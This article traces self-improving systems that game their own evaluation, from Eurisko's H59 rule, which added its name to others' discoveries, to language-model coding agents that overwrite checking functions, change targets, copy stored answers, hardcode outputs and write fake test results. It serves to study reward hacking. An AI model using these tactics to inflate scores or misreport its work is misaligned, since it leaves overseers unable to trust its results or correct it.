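# Self-improving systems that game their own evaluation, from Eurisko to modern coding agents

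## What does it mean for a self-improving system to game its own evaluation?

A self-improving system is a computer program that changes itself and keeps the changes that raise a score. It may change its rules, its code or its weights (the numbers that a neural network acquires in training). Such programs go back at least to Eurisko in the early 1980s. Most current ones use a large language model, a neural network that produces text and code. They rewrite the harness, which is the code that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure to follow, without changing the model itself. In both old and new systems, the score can go up while the system gets no better. Researchers call this gaming, or reward hacking.

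### The improvement loop

These systems run in a loop. The system proposes a change, an evaluator scores the changed version, and a selection rule keeps or discards the change. The next round starts from whichever version survived. The evaluator can be a set of tests, a benchmark script, a bookkeeping rule or a model acting as judge.

Suppose a program can edit its own routine for sorting lists of numbers. Each version's score is the number of tests it passes out of ten. Each test gives the routine a jumbled list and one second of processor time, then checks that no number in the output is smaller than the number before it. The current routine passes six tests. The program tries an edit, and the new version passes eight, so the program keeps it. The next edit passes only seven, so the program goes back to the version that scored eight and tries another edit.

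*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-sized version, AIDE², which revises the code of an agent that does machine-learning research. A second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then proposes a rewrite. The rewritten agent works through a fixed set of tasks on a fixed budget, and its grade is its average result on data it never sees. A fixed rule keeps the version with the highest grade. Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778.

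The term "self-improving" is also used more broadly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers under a definition that includes systems that improve only their own outputs. Chen, Wang and Qu object that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" cover both a model that corrects its own draft and an agent that rewrites its own codebase. Correcting a draft doesn't change the model, so it approaches the next task no differently. Even the sorting program improves itself only if it uses the sorting routine in its own work.

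This matters for gaming because a change to the system itself carries over into later rounds, while a bad output is only one bad file. When AIDE² accepts a rewrite, the next round starts from that code, including any false gain. A loop that improves only an output can fail in the same ways, because it also proposes, scores and selects candidates, and it is often easier to study.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter scale from Yampolskiy. Plain self-modification changes code without necessarily improving it. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework, and strong recursive self-improvement raises the ability to improve. The paper finds no deployed system that has convincingly reached the strong form. Srikanth and colleagues did try one of their discovered agents as the rewriter. It kept producing accepted improvements, but noise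 and cost kept them from determining whether it performed differently from the human-built agent in that role.

### Proxy score and true objective

The proxy score is the number the loop uses for selection. In the sorting example, it is the number of tests passed. The true objective is what the designers want, which here is a routine that sorts any list correctly and quickly. They can usually measure it only in part and afterwards. A system games its evaluation when its proxy score rises without a matching rise in the true objective. People often summarize this danger with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

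Defining gaming exactly requires a task where the proxy reward and the true reward are both easy to compute. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds such a task from an arithmetic game. A model receives some numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, and must combine them to reach a target, such as 57 (83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10). It returns two files, one with its answer and one with the test that checks the answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if a separate check finds the answer correct for the original numbers and target. A model games the evaluation when its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

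Most scores are a matter of degree, so gaming has to be identified by comparing scores. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) takes the share of visible tests that a program passes and subtracts the share it passes of held-out tests, which the system cannot see while it optimises. An earlier version of the study looked at attempts to speed up code, and labelled an attempt as reward hacking when the public score improved and the private score did not. This second comparison is the closest to an improvement loop. Held-out tests are only a sample of what the designers want, so a gap of zero does not prove that the program is correct.

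Some definitions ask for more. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a property of two scoring rules, which they write as J₁ and J₂. The pair is hackable if there are two ways of behaving, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for the attic. The proxy gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner values those outcomes at 1 and 2. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than an existing baseline behaviour would earn. Both definitions require a loss of true reward, which seems too lenient for a self-improving system, since a loop that accepts a worthless change has already recorded progress that did not happen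 and will build on it.

### Four routes to a false gain

The sorting program could reach ten out of ten in at least four ways without writing a better sorting routine.

The system could take credit for others' work. The edited routine passes each list to the programming language's built-in sorting function and returns the result. Whether this is gaming depends on the true objective. The edit is sensible if the designers wanted sorted lists, but if they wanted a program that writes better sorting code, the ten passes are due to someone else's work. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give the analogy of a student who copies a classmate's homework. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes a modern form in which coding agents with a bug to repair download the maintainers' published fix and build their patch from it. Eurisko's rule H59,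 which attached its own name to other rules' discoveries, is another example.

Tampering with the evaluator means changing the test, its inputs or its records. A program being tested on sorting might rewrite the test file so that every check reports success, or replace the jumbled lists with sorted ones. Khalifa and colleagues observed both kinds of tampering in models they trained. One model overwrote the checking function so that it always returned "true", and another changed the target from 57 to 175, a number it had managed to reach.

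A program can also exploit what a test omits, leaving the evaluator untouched. The ten sorting tests check that the output is in order but not that it contains the input numbers, so a routine that returns an empty list passes all ten. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports a real case in which researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs ran GenProg, a program that repairs software by random variation and selection, on a faulty sorting program. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests scored as being in order.

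Finally, the program could escape a resource limit. Its routine is too slow for the one-second allowance, so the edit moves the sorting to a second process that isn't timed. Lehman and colleagues describe a real case in which a limit on processor use led GenProg to produce programs that slept forever and so used no processor time. What a score means depends partly on the resource budget. Srikanth and colleagues give every version of the agent the same budget, so that a higher score has to come from a better method, not from more computing.

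The routes overlap. In another case that Lehman and colleagues collected, an evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the test then gave full marks to every program it compared with the missing files. The program tampered with the evaluation, but this worked because the test didn't check for missing files. Skalse and colleagues call the line between tampering and other gaming "somewhat imprecise", because a good enough scoring rule could penalise tampering like any other bad behaviour. The distinction is still useful in practice, because locking the test file stops a program from rewriting it but does nothing about the empty list.

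### Overfitting, noise and false reports

Honest overfitting is one of three things that can look like gaming. It occurs when a general method works better on the cases in the test than on cases outside it. Suppose an edit makes the sorting routine faster but also makes it drop repeated numbers by mistake. If none of the ten lists contains a repeat, the score rises to ten, but the routine fails on lists that do. A routine that recognises the ten lists and returns stored answers is gaming the test. Both routines would pass the visible tests and fail held-out ones, so the scores alone may not distinguish them, and someone has to read the code.

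Khalifa and colleagues give examples of both reward hacking and bugs from models they trained. When asked for a function that adds up squares, one model wrote code that returned 6 for the first visible test, 14 for the second and 0 for everything else. They class this as reward hacking. On another problem, a model wrote a general procedure but left out one step that the visible tests did not cover, which they class as a bug.

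Some cases fall between the two. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents contest problems and withheld some of the tests. They created a separate category for programs that solve small cases by brute force and return a fixed guess for large ones, because such a program might be a best effort. They also found legitimate programs that passed every visible test but failed a withheld one. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, one agent wrote a database whose features worked individually but broke in combination, so it passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate, but their measure of reward hacking still counts it. A measure based on the gap between visible and held-out test results will therefore include a good deal of overfitting that someone reading the code would excuse.

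Noise is easier to rule out than gaming, because lucky gains tend to shrink when the same version runs again, while an agent that has stored the answers passes every time. A language model gives different answers on different runs, so an agent that solves five tasks out of ten today may solve six tomorrow, and a loop that picks the highest of many such scores will pick some lucky ones. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own harness and deals with this noise by testing in stages. On one benchmark, each new version was tested on 10 tasks, the more promising ones on 60 and the strongest on 200.

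A false report is model output that describes an action the model did not take. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside their agent, sometimes wrote a command to run tests and the output of six passing tests without calling any tool. If the loop scores the agent by running real tests, the false report doesn't raise the score and is only an error. It becomes gaming when an evaluator accepts the written report as evidence.

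### Why intent does not matter

The definition of gaming does not require intent. GenProg makes random changes to code and builds new versions from those that pass more tests. It has no model of the tests or of the people who wrote them, but it still arrived at the empty list because selection kept whatever scored well. Language models sometimes write out a plan to get around a check before doing so. Such a plan is useful evidence of how a false gain arose, but a gain can be false without one.

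Researchers can therefore classify runs by what the system did. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, decided before analysing any data to count a run as reward hacking if the agent hardcodes an answer or modifies the test files, even if its solution turns out to be correct. Gabor and colleagues saw Gemini, Google's model, edit the test script before its final run and then submit a solution that also passed the original script. This is reward hacking by Gomez's rule but not by the measure in *Countdown-Code*, because the true reward was 1. The edit interfered with the evaluator but produced no false gain. In other runs Gemini deleted the test script after passing it, which Gabor and colleagues attributed to a habit of tidying up. They may well be right, but researchers can record that the file was deleted and the solution was correct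 without settling why Gemini deleted it.

### Who produces the score, who can alter it and who can see it

Whether a self-improving system can game its evaluation depends largely on how its builders set up the evaluator. We can assess any such setup by asking who produces the score, who can alter it, and who can see it.

If the sorting program can write to the folder that holds the tests, it can tamper with them. If it can only read the folder, it can still store the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents whose workspace held saved results from earlier evaluations. The agents searched the files, found the expected answer for the current case and copied it word for word, without altering anything. Returning an empty list requires even less access, since GenProg did it while receiving only a count of passed tests. Keeping the tests out of reach therefore doesn't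 prevent gaming when the tests are weak.

The answers can differ between parts of one system. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot modify the process that picks which versions to build on, and its agent never sees the results of the hidden tests when it attempts the tasks in Polyglot, one of its two benchmarks. However, *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), which analyses the released logs, notes that a separate model in the system reads the record of a failed task, including the hidden-test results, and proposes the next change to the agent's code. This model is told to keep its proposal general, which is a weaker safeguard than never showing it the results.

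Improvement is self-judged to the degree that the system produces the score that decides what it keeps, can alter that score, or can see how the evaluator arrives at it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) separates what a system updates from where its improvement signal comes from. Self-judgement concerns only the signal, so a program can rewrite all of its own code and still be judged by a wholly external test. Chen and colleagues rank signals by strength, from formal verifiers, which check a result by proof, to a model's unaided opinion of its own work. AIDE² is near the external end of the scale, because the agent being revised never sees the data behind its grade and the rule for keeping a version is fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine is somewhat more self-judged, and a model that grades its own answers and then trains on those grades is at the self-judged end.

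## What did Eurisko's heuristics do to their own scores?

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived Eurisko in 1976 as a program that would make discoveries in many subjects and find better ways of making them. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program scored its own rules, and how one of the first rules it wrote reached almost the highest possible score by taking a share of the credit for other rules' discoveries.

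Eurisko grew out of AM, a program Lenat wrote for his doctorate. AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. It combined and altered the concepts until it arrived at arithmetic and prime numbers, but its results began to worsen after about 200 discoveries. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), which draws on interviews with Lenat, reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat decided that heuristics about sets were little use for studying numbers, and that the program had to be able to find new heuristics.

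### Units, slots and Worth

Eurisko kept its knowledge in records that Lenat called units. Each unit described one thing, such as a mathematical operation, a weapon or a heuristic, in named entries called slots. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game, had slots for the kind of thing it was and the damage it did. A slot named MyCreator held the name of the unit's creator. For the energy gun this was Lenat, who typed in the unit on 4 June 1981. When a heuristic made a unit, the slot held the heuristic's name.

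The energy gun had two Worth scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1000. One measured how useful the weapon was on a ship, and it fell from 500 to 100 as simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to stop it. The other measured how useful the concept had been to Eurisko's own research, and it fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time on analogies between energy guns and other weapons and got little out of them. Heuristics had Worth scores too, and Lenat mentions that very general methods, such as generating candidates and testing them, scored fairly low because few of them had ever produced a useful result.

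A surviving run log from 20 March 1981 (Lenat, 1981) shows how Eurisko used its Worth scores. The log lists a little under half of its tasks as promising, and each of these is labeled with the heuristic to credit, or in some cases two. The log also prints parts of several heuristics. One gives each task it proposes a priority equal to the average of its own Worth and the Worth of the unit to study. Another looks up the creators of new units, picks out those whose products have led nowhere, and deletes any whose Worth has fallen to 175 or below. Worth therefore influenced both what Eurisko worked on and which of its rules survived. It was the proxy score of an improvement loop, and the evaluator was a set of bookkeeping rules inside the program.

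### Rules that changed rules

Heuristics could work on heuristics because each one was a unit like any other. A rule for generalising useful operations applied to other rules just as it applied to multiplication. Lenat saw no need for a separate class of rules about rules.

Lenat gives an example in which Eurisko's bookkeeping worked as he intended. Eurisko had used a heuristic called H12 successfully many times, so another heuristic proposed generalising it. H12's quick first test of whether it might be relevant to a task joined several conditions with "and", and Eurisko made a copy that joined them with "or". Records of the copy's runs showed that it passed its first test much more often than H12 had, but was truly relevant no more often and was no faster. Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them, a rule against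 replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, stayed in the program permanently.

Eurisko could also edit its own program code, though with less success. Lenat had written units for 200 common functions of Lisp, the programming language he used, and for about half of Eurisko's own functions. Lisp's EQUAL function compares the contents of two structures, while its EQ function only checks whether they are the same object in memory, which is faster. Eurisko had a rule that favoured faster functions, so it replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own code. Most of these substitutions were bugs, but a few were improvements. Lenat had also represented the control loop, which chose what to do next, as units so that Eurisko could improve it, but by his account every attempt ended in bugs.

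Eurisko modified itself less in practice than its design allowed. *Overview of EURISKO* (Greiner, 1981), a draft by a colleague of Lenat's at Stanford, describes nearly everything in the system as explicit and easy to modify, but adds that the user still made almost all of the significant changes.

### H59

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, and its Worth soon reached 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but they couldn't tell from reading the rule why it was so valuable, so they watched it run. Whenever another rule produced a conjecture of high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko then credited both rules.

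Lenat does not give the formula that turned credit into Worth, so the numbers below are only an illustration. Suppose every rule starts with a Worth of 500. Each time a valuable conjecture appears, the Worth of every rule listed as a discoverer moves a tenth of the way from its current value to 1000. Ten rules take turns making these conjectures, so each makes one in ten and is listed only on those. H59 makes none of them but adds its name to the list of discoverers for every one.

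| Valuable conjectures so far | Worth of each honest rule | Worth of H59 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 10 | 550 | 826 |
| 20 | 595 | 939 |
| 60 | 734 | 999 |

The false credit then compounds, because Worth affects what the program does next. Suppose a heuristic with a Worth of 700 proposes two tasks after the sixtieth conjecture, one to study H59 and one to study a rule without false credit. If priorities are averages, as they are for the heuristic in the 1981 log, the first task gets about 850 and the second gets 717. Eurisko would work on H59 first. Any variants it made of H59 might also add their names to conjectures, and their Worth would rise in the same way. Nothing in this scheme counteracts the effect, since the other rules lose no credit when H59 gains some. In the later systems of John Holland and Eric Baum, rules had to pay one another for credit.

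H59 got credit for others' work by changing the list of names that the evaluator used to judge it, so it is also a case of evaluator tampering. Unlike the "or" copy of H12, it did not have to do anything useful to keep its place.

Lenat does not explain how H59 arose, but the 1981 log shows the kind of edits Eurisko made. In one, the program copied a heuristic called H1 with a single name changed, from H1 to H1-2. The name was part of a formula that averaged the named heuristic's Worth into the Worth of a new conjecture. The log also shows copies of a unit that differed only in their Worth, with 26 or 283 in place of 300. Names and scores were ordinary data that a small edit could alter. A few such edits, plus a bookkeeping system that kept whatever scored well, could plausibly produce something like H59 without the program having any notion of cheating.

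### The protected code

Lenat found this kind of gaming particularly hard to prevent. He attributed this to the rules' full access to Eurisko's code, which would include any safeguard he added. If he had written a check to remove undeserved names from the list of discoverers, a rule could have edited that check, or a second check that guarded the first. A rule that happened to disable the check would have gained Worth, and the program would have tended to keep it. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

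Lenat does not list what the protected code did or say whether any rule found another way to inflate its Worth. As he describes it, H59 only wrote its name in a slot and did not edit any code. Making the code read-only would not have stopped that unless the protected part also controlled which rules could write to the slot, or worked out for itself which rule had made each discovery. Eurisko probably lost little from the restriction, because its edits to its own control code had gone so badly. AIDE² applies the same idea by preventing its agent from changing the rule that decides which version to keep.

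Lenat gives a second example of what could go wrong when heuristics were used to evaluate other heuristics. During what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. The new heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to choose it as one of the first to delete, which ended the problem.

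This rule did not game anything, since it never raised its own score. It could still have deleted most of what the program had learned about its own methods, and only the order of deletion prevented this. It's not clear that the protected code would have helped, because deleting a bad heuristic was a normal part of Eurisko's work, and a safeguard would have needed to tell a sensible deletion from a disastrous one.

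### Winning Traveller through its loopholes

Eurisko's best-known success, in the science-fiction war game Traveller, also came from exploiting loopholes, but this time Lenat was happy with the result. Each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships, with about 50 parameters to set for each ship. The rules ran to well over a hundred pages. Lenat, who had never played the game, typed 146 units describing it into Eurisko, along with a starting fleet of 20 large ships.

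Eurisko improved its designs by running simulated battles, which took between 2 and 30 minutes each. After a battle, it compared the two fleets and proposed several general rules that could each explain the win. It tested these rules against records of earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight. The surviving rules then guided the next round of designs. One of these rules was to choose a nearly extreme solution rather than an extreme one.

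Most human entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 big ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had concluded from a mathematical model that such a fleet was the best possible. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank about 5. After four exchanges it had 46 ships left and the enemy had one.

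Some of Eurisko's advantages came from oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 aboard, which was still enough. Most ships also carried a single laser that was useless in combat except to absorb damage.

A third oddity decided the final. In one simulation, the only survivor on one side was a lifeboat that nothing could hit, and Eurisko added a similar boat to its fleet. Lenat pointed out to his last opponent that if Eurisko were losing, he could leave this boat in front, withdraw the other ships for repair and in effect restart the battle as often as he liked. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

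The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and banned the repair of damaged ships. According to Johnson, they announced the final version only a week or so before the event. Many of Eurisko's old designs were now useless, but its general heuristics still applied, and it won again with a new fleet of very fast ships without armour. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if Eurisko entered and won a third time, so he withdrew it.

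Whether Eurisko gamed its evaluation with the Traveller fleets depends on the true objective. Lenat says that Eurisko had found unrealistic loopholes in the rules rather than principles of naval design, and that this was not in itself bad, because the aim was to win the tournament. By that standard the score was sound, because Eurisko won its simulated battles and then beat opponents whose fleets it had never seen, which made the tournament a kind of held-out test. If Lenat had wanted designs for real warships, the same fleet would plainly have exploited the test, and the tournament could not have revealed this because it used the same rules as the simulator.

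Eurisko had help from Lenat. By the time he wrote his paper, the program had spent 1,300 hours of computing time on Traveller. After every 12 hours or so, he reviewed the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. That comes to roughly a hundred reviews. He credited himself with 60% of the win and Eurisko with 40%, and added that neither could have won without the other. He doesn't explain how he arrived at the figures.

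A rule such as H59 could have gained undeserved credit in Eurisko's records, but it would also have had to pass Lenat's review the next morning. The heuristics behind the winning fleets had passed both simulated battles and Lenat's review, so we can learn little from the Traveller wins about what Eurisko would have kept without his help.

### How good is the evidence?

The tournaments were public, and Lenat cites a report on the 1981 competition in a Traveller magazine, which printed the fleet's complete design. He offers only one paragraph on H59, without the rule's code, its date or the record of a run. There is also no count of how often such rules appeared, so the case shows that this kind of failure can happen but not how common it was. I see no particular reason to doubt the paragraph, since it reports a fault in his own program.

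Johnson's version, a year later, describes the same mechanism with different details. In it, the rule searches the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and inserts its own name in their MyCreator slots. Lenat's paper describes conjectures instead of concepts and mentions only a list of discoverers. Johnson had interviewed Lenat, so his article is not independent confirmation. He also writes that the heuristic had in effect "learned how to cheat", which is more dramatic than calling it a bookkeeping error and suggests more understanding than Lenat's account supports.

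Later retellings are even less accurate. An online commenter, jonoff, noticed that a 2009 *New Yorker* article has Lenat describing ships with powerful weapons but no defence or mobility, which fits neither fleet. The 1981 ships were mostly slow but heavily armoured, and the 1982 ships had no armour but were mostly very fast. Lenat may have merged the two in his memory after nearly thirty years.

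The wiki of the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, calls Eurisko one of the first recursively self-improving systems. That is fair if it means only that the program wrote rules that helped it write more rules. But its results in mathematics were modest. In about 500 hours, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting, a judgement that people later confirmed. Only 11 of the 200 were valuable new heuristics, and Lenat admits that none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

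Lenat soon had doubts about why his programs had worked. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), he and Brown shifted much of the credit from the heuristics to the way the programs represented their subject. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short piece of Lisp. Lisp has deep roots in mathematics, so a small change to the code for one useful concept often gave the code for another. Lenat's 1983 paper gives the example of a test for "a set whose members are all sets". Replacing "set" with "list" throughout produces a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. He writes that this makes AM's success look much more like a fluke.

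Heuristics did not fit Lisp as naturally. The conditions and actions in early heuristics could run to more than a page of code, and random changes to them almost always produced rubbish. Over six years, Lenat and his colleagues broke this code into many small slots, shrinking the average piece from 60 lines to 3. Changes then began to produce useful rules again. A good part of Eurisko's ability to improve itself therefore came from people redesigning how its heuristics were written.

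Even when no rule was gaming it, Worth may have shown only that good results followed when a rule ran, not that the rule was needed. In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to a mailing list for AI researchers, Dietterich (1987) counts three successive explanations of AM's success and failure, based first on heuristics, then on representation, and then on a lack of common-sense knowledge. He objects that nobody had tested any of them rigorously. He guessed that AM's ways of creating concepts led into a region so full of interesting mathematics that the heuristics hardly mattered. As partial evidence, he cites a program by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, that rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and much else by applying a set of operations by brute force. If Dietterich was right about AM, and the same was true of Eurisko, a heuristic could also have gained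 a high Worth without gaming it, mainly by working in a rich area.

In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Ken Haase of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came closer to a test by partly rebuilding AM and Eurisko from Lenat's descriptions. He found that the heuristic behind AM's move from sets to numbers could work only once, because it could not take the concepts it produced as input. AM's "numbers" were also just lists of identical tokens. Lenat connected them with number when he named the concept, so here too a person had done some of the work that readers credited to the program.

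Until recently, nobody outside Lenat's circle could check Eurisko itself, because he had kept the code private and later said he had no copy. He died in August 2023. That November, a programmer known as White_Flame found his old files in an archive of Stanford's computer system and described the find in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. A password had protected the files during Lenat's lifetime. Another programmer, seveno4, has since published a version that runs on a modern revival of the Lisp system Lenat used.

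Neither reports a run in which H59 reappears. The rule is also missing from the March 1981 log, where new heuristics are named after their parents, as H1-1 and H1-2 are, so it probably comes from a different version of the program. With the recovered code, someone could add a rule that puts its name on other rules' conjectures, measure how fast its Worth rises, and test how much of the bookkeeping must be inaccessible to it before the rise stops.

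## Did self-modifying and program-evolving systems before language models do the same?

Several earlier systems also gamed their evaluations, including some that did not modify themselves. Their changes came from random mutation or simple learning rules. John Holland's classifier systems, Eric Baum's Hayek machine and Jürgen Schmidhuber's success-story learners changed their own rules and used reward to decide which changes to keep. Others evolved programs without modifying themselves, such as GenProg, which edited other people's software.

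### Rules that paid one another

A classifier system is a set of if-then rules, each with a number called its strength. *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (Grefenstette, 1988) describes a simplified version. Every rule that matches the current situation bids a fixed fraction of its strength, and the system picks one at random, with better odds for higher bids. The chosen rule acts, which creates a new situation, and the process repeats until a situation brings a reward. A genetic algorithm then breeds new rules by recombining parts of the strong ones. The system is therefore self-improving, although its breeding procedure is fixed.

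Rules that act early are hard to credit. In chess, the move that decides a game may come long before checkmate. Holland's solution, from the mid-1980s, was the bucket brigade, in which each rule pays its bid to the rule that acted just before it. If rule i acts and rule j acts next, the strength of rule i changes as follows, where b is the fraction that rules bid:

new Sᵢ = Sᵢ − bSᵢ + bSⱼ

For the last rule in a chain, the outside reward replaces Sⱼ. Suppose three rules always act in the same order, each starts with a strength of 100, b is 0.1 and the reward is 500. On the first run, the last rule gives up 10 and receives 50, so it rises to 140, while the other two each give up 10 and receive 10. On the second run, the last rule passes 14 to the middle rule, which gives up 10 and rises to 104. On the third run, the middle rule passes 10.4 to the first rule, which starts to gain as well. If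 the reward stays the same, all three strengths approach 500.

Holland's full version, unlike Grefenstette's, lets several rules act at once, and they usually share the reward. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) point out in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that a rule can then profit just by being active when the reward arrives, even if it makes the system perform worse. Suppose a rule earns 100 every time it acts. A second rule begins to act alongside it, takes half of each reward, and causes one attempt in five to fail. The average total reward per attempt falls from 100 to 80, but the second rule still collects an average of 40. It gains strength as long as it bids less than 40, and the genetic algorithm then breeds more rules like it.

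This is close to what H59 did in Eurisko, except that the free-riding rule does not have to alter any record. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, had already compared Eurisko with biological ecosystems and markets, asking which strategies would come to dominate each. They answered "self-rewarding" for Eurisko and "productive and wary" for markets with enforced property rights, though they presented many of their points as hypotheses to test.

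It's not clear how much free riding held classifier systems back. *Emergent Behaviors of Classifier Systems* (Forrest and Miller, 1989) reported that researchers had struggled to build systems that learned long chains of rules, and that nobody really knew why some designs worked and others didn't. Free riding was one of several possible reasons for the difficulty.

### The Hayek machine

Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, proposed the Hayek machine, a design meant to reward each part of a system for improving the whole. Named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, it consists of many small programs, called agents, each with its own money.

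In the version Baum and Durdanovic tested, the system auctions the whole problem to one agent at a time. Each agent works out what it would do next and bids its estimate of what the result is worth, up to the money it has. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, carries out its planned actions, and then collects any outside reward plus the price the next winner pays. Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves, and the system deletes any agent whose money falls below its starting capital.

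Under these rules some agent always owns the problem, no agent has to sell, and whatever one agent pays another receives. If an agent buys a half-solved puzzle for 60 and makes it worse, so that no other agent will pay more than 50, it loses 10. If it does nothing, it can get back about 60, less a small charge for computing time. To profit, it has to leave the puzzle worth more than it paid or find a buyer that bids too much, and such buyers soon go broke.

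Baum and Durdanovic tested the Hayek machine mainly on Blocks World, a puzzle in which the system copies a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks among three other stacks. It is rewarded only if it declares the copy finished and the copy is correct. The best run solved almost 90% of problems with 200-block stacks. Hundreds of agents acted in turn on a single problem, some removing wrong blocks and most adding right ones, until one declared the copy finished. The other learning methods they tried managed eight blocks at most. However, the Hayek machine had a built-in instruction that counted correctly placed blocks, and without it the machine managed about 50 blocks. It also solved 15 commercial puzzles of a sliding-car game called Rush Hour and learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

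Baum and Durdanovic then tested what happened when they broke their own rules. When they changed the bookkeeping so that money could appear from nowhere, the system learned to exploit this instead of solving the puzzles, though its agents still came from random mutation. In other runs they chose each auction's winner by lottery, with odds in proportion to the bids, as some classifier systems did. Those runs never got past six blocks. The lottery result shows only that learning broke down, but the runs with free money are a clear case of gaming.

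In a more ambitious version of the Hayek machine, some agents wrote or rewrote other agents and took a share of their profits. This is the closest the machine came to Eurisko's rules about rules. Baum and Durdanovic compared this version with a control run that replaced the written agents with mutated ones. The written agents did 30% to 50% better, but writing them took so much computing time that this version performed no better overall than the simple one.

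Conserving money stops agents from creating credit inside the system, but it can't correct a bad reward from outside. If Blocks World had paid for wrong copies, the market would have favoured agents that built them. *Economy of Minds* (2026) has since extended Baum's scheme to language-model agents, which share one model and differ in their prompts, bids and wealth.

### The success-story algorithm

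A learner that keeps changing itself also needs to know which of its changes helped. This is hard because a change may help only much later, by making some other change possible. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) presents a method that never accepts a change permanently. The learner saves its settings before each change. From time to time it checks whether it has received reward faster since the change than before it, and restores the saved settings if not.

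At each check, the algorithm records a checkpoint with the time and the total reward so far. Write R(t) for the total reward by time t, and t₁, t₂, …, t_V for the earlier checkpoints that are still on record, oldest first. After every check, the following must hold:

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < … < [R(t) − R(t_V)]/(t − t_V)

Each term is the average reward per step from one checkpoint to the present, so the average must be higher for each later checkpoint. If the newest checkpoint fails this test, the algorithm undoes every change made since that checkpoint, deletes it and tests the one before.

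In this made-up example, a learner makes changes A, B and C just after its checks at steps 100, 200 and 300. Its total reward by step 500 is 80.

| Checkpoint (step) | Total reward by then | Change made next | Average reward from then to step 300 | Average reward from then to step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0 | none | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| 100 | 10 | A | 0.250 | 0.175 |
| 200 | 30 | B | 0.300 | 0.167 |
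| 300 | 60 | C | – | 0.100 |

At step 300 the averages increase down the column, so the algorithm keeps A and B. By step 500 reward has slowed. The algorithm undoes C, because 0.100 is less than 0.167. It then undoes B, because 0.167 is less than 0.175, even though B passed the earlier check. It keeps A. The algorithm will usually undo a change that brings one burst of reward and nothing afterwards, as it did with B.

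Schmidhuber and colleagues tried this on a learner that searched for short programs to steer an agent to goals in a maze. After each success, the learner made the instructions it had just used more likely to appear in later programs. These adjustments sometimes made later goals harder to find. After finding the fifth goal, the learner favoured the simplest program for reaching it so strongly that it had trouble finding the sixth. When no reward came, the algorithm reversed some of the adjustments, and the search sped up. When learning carried over between sets of goals, the learner with the algorithm ended with 63 adjustments in force, compared with 996 without it, and needed fewer than half as many steps.

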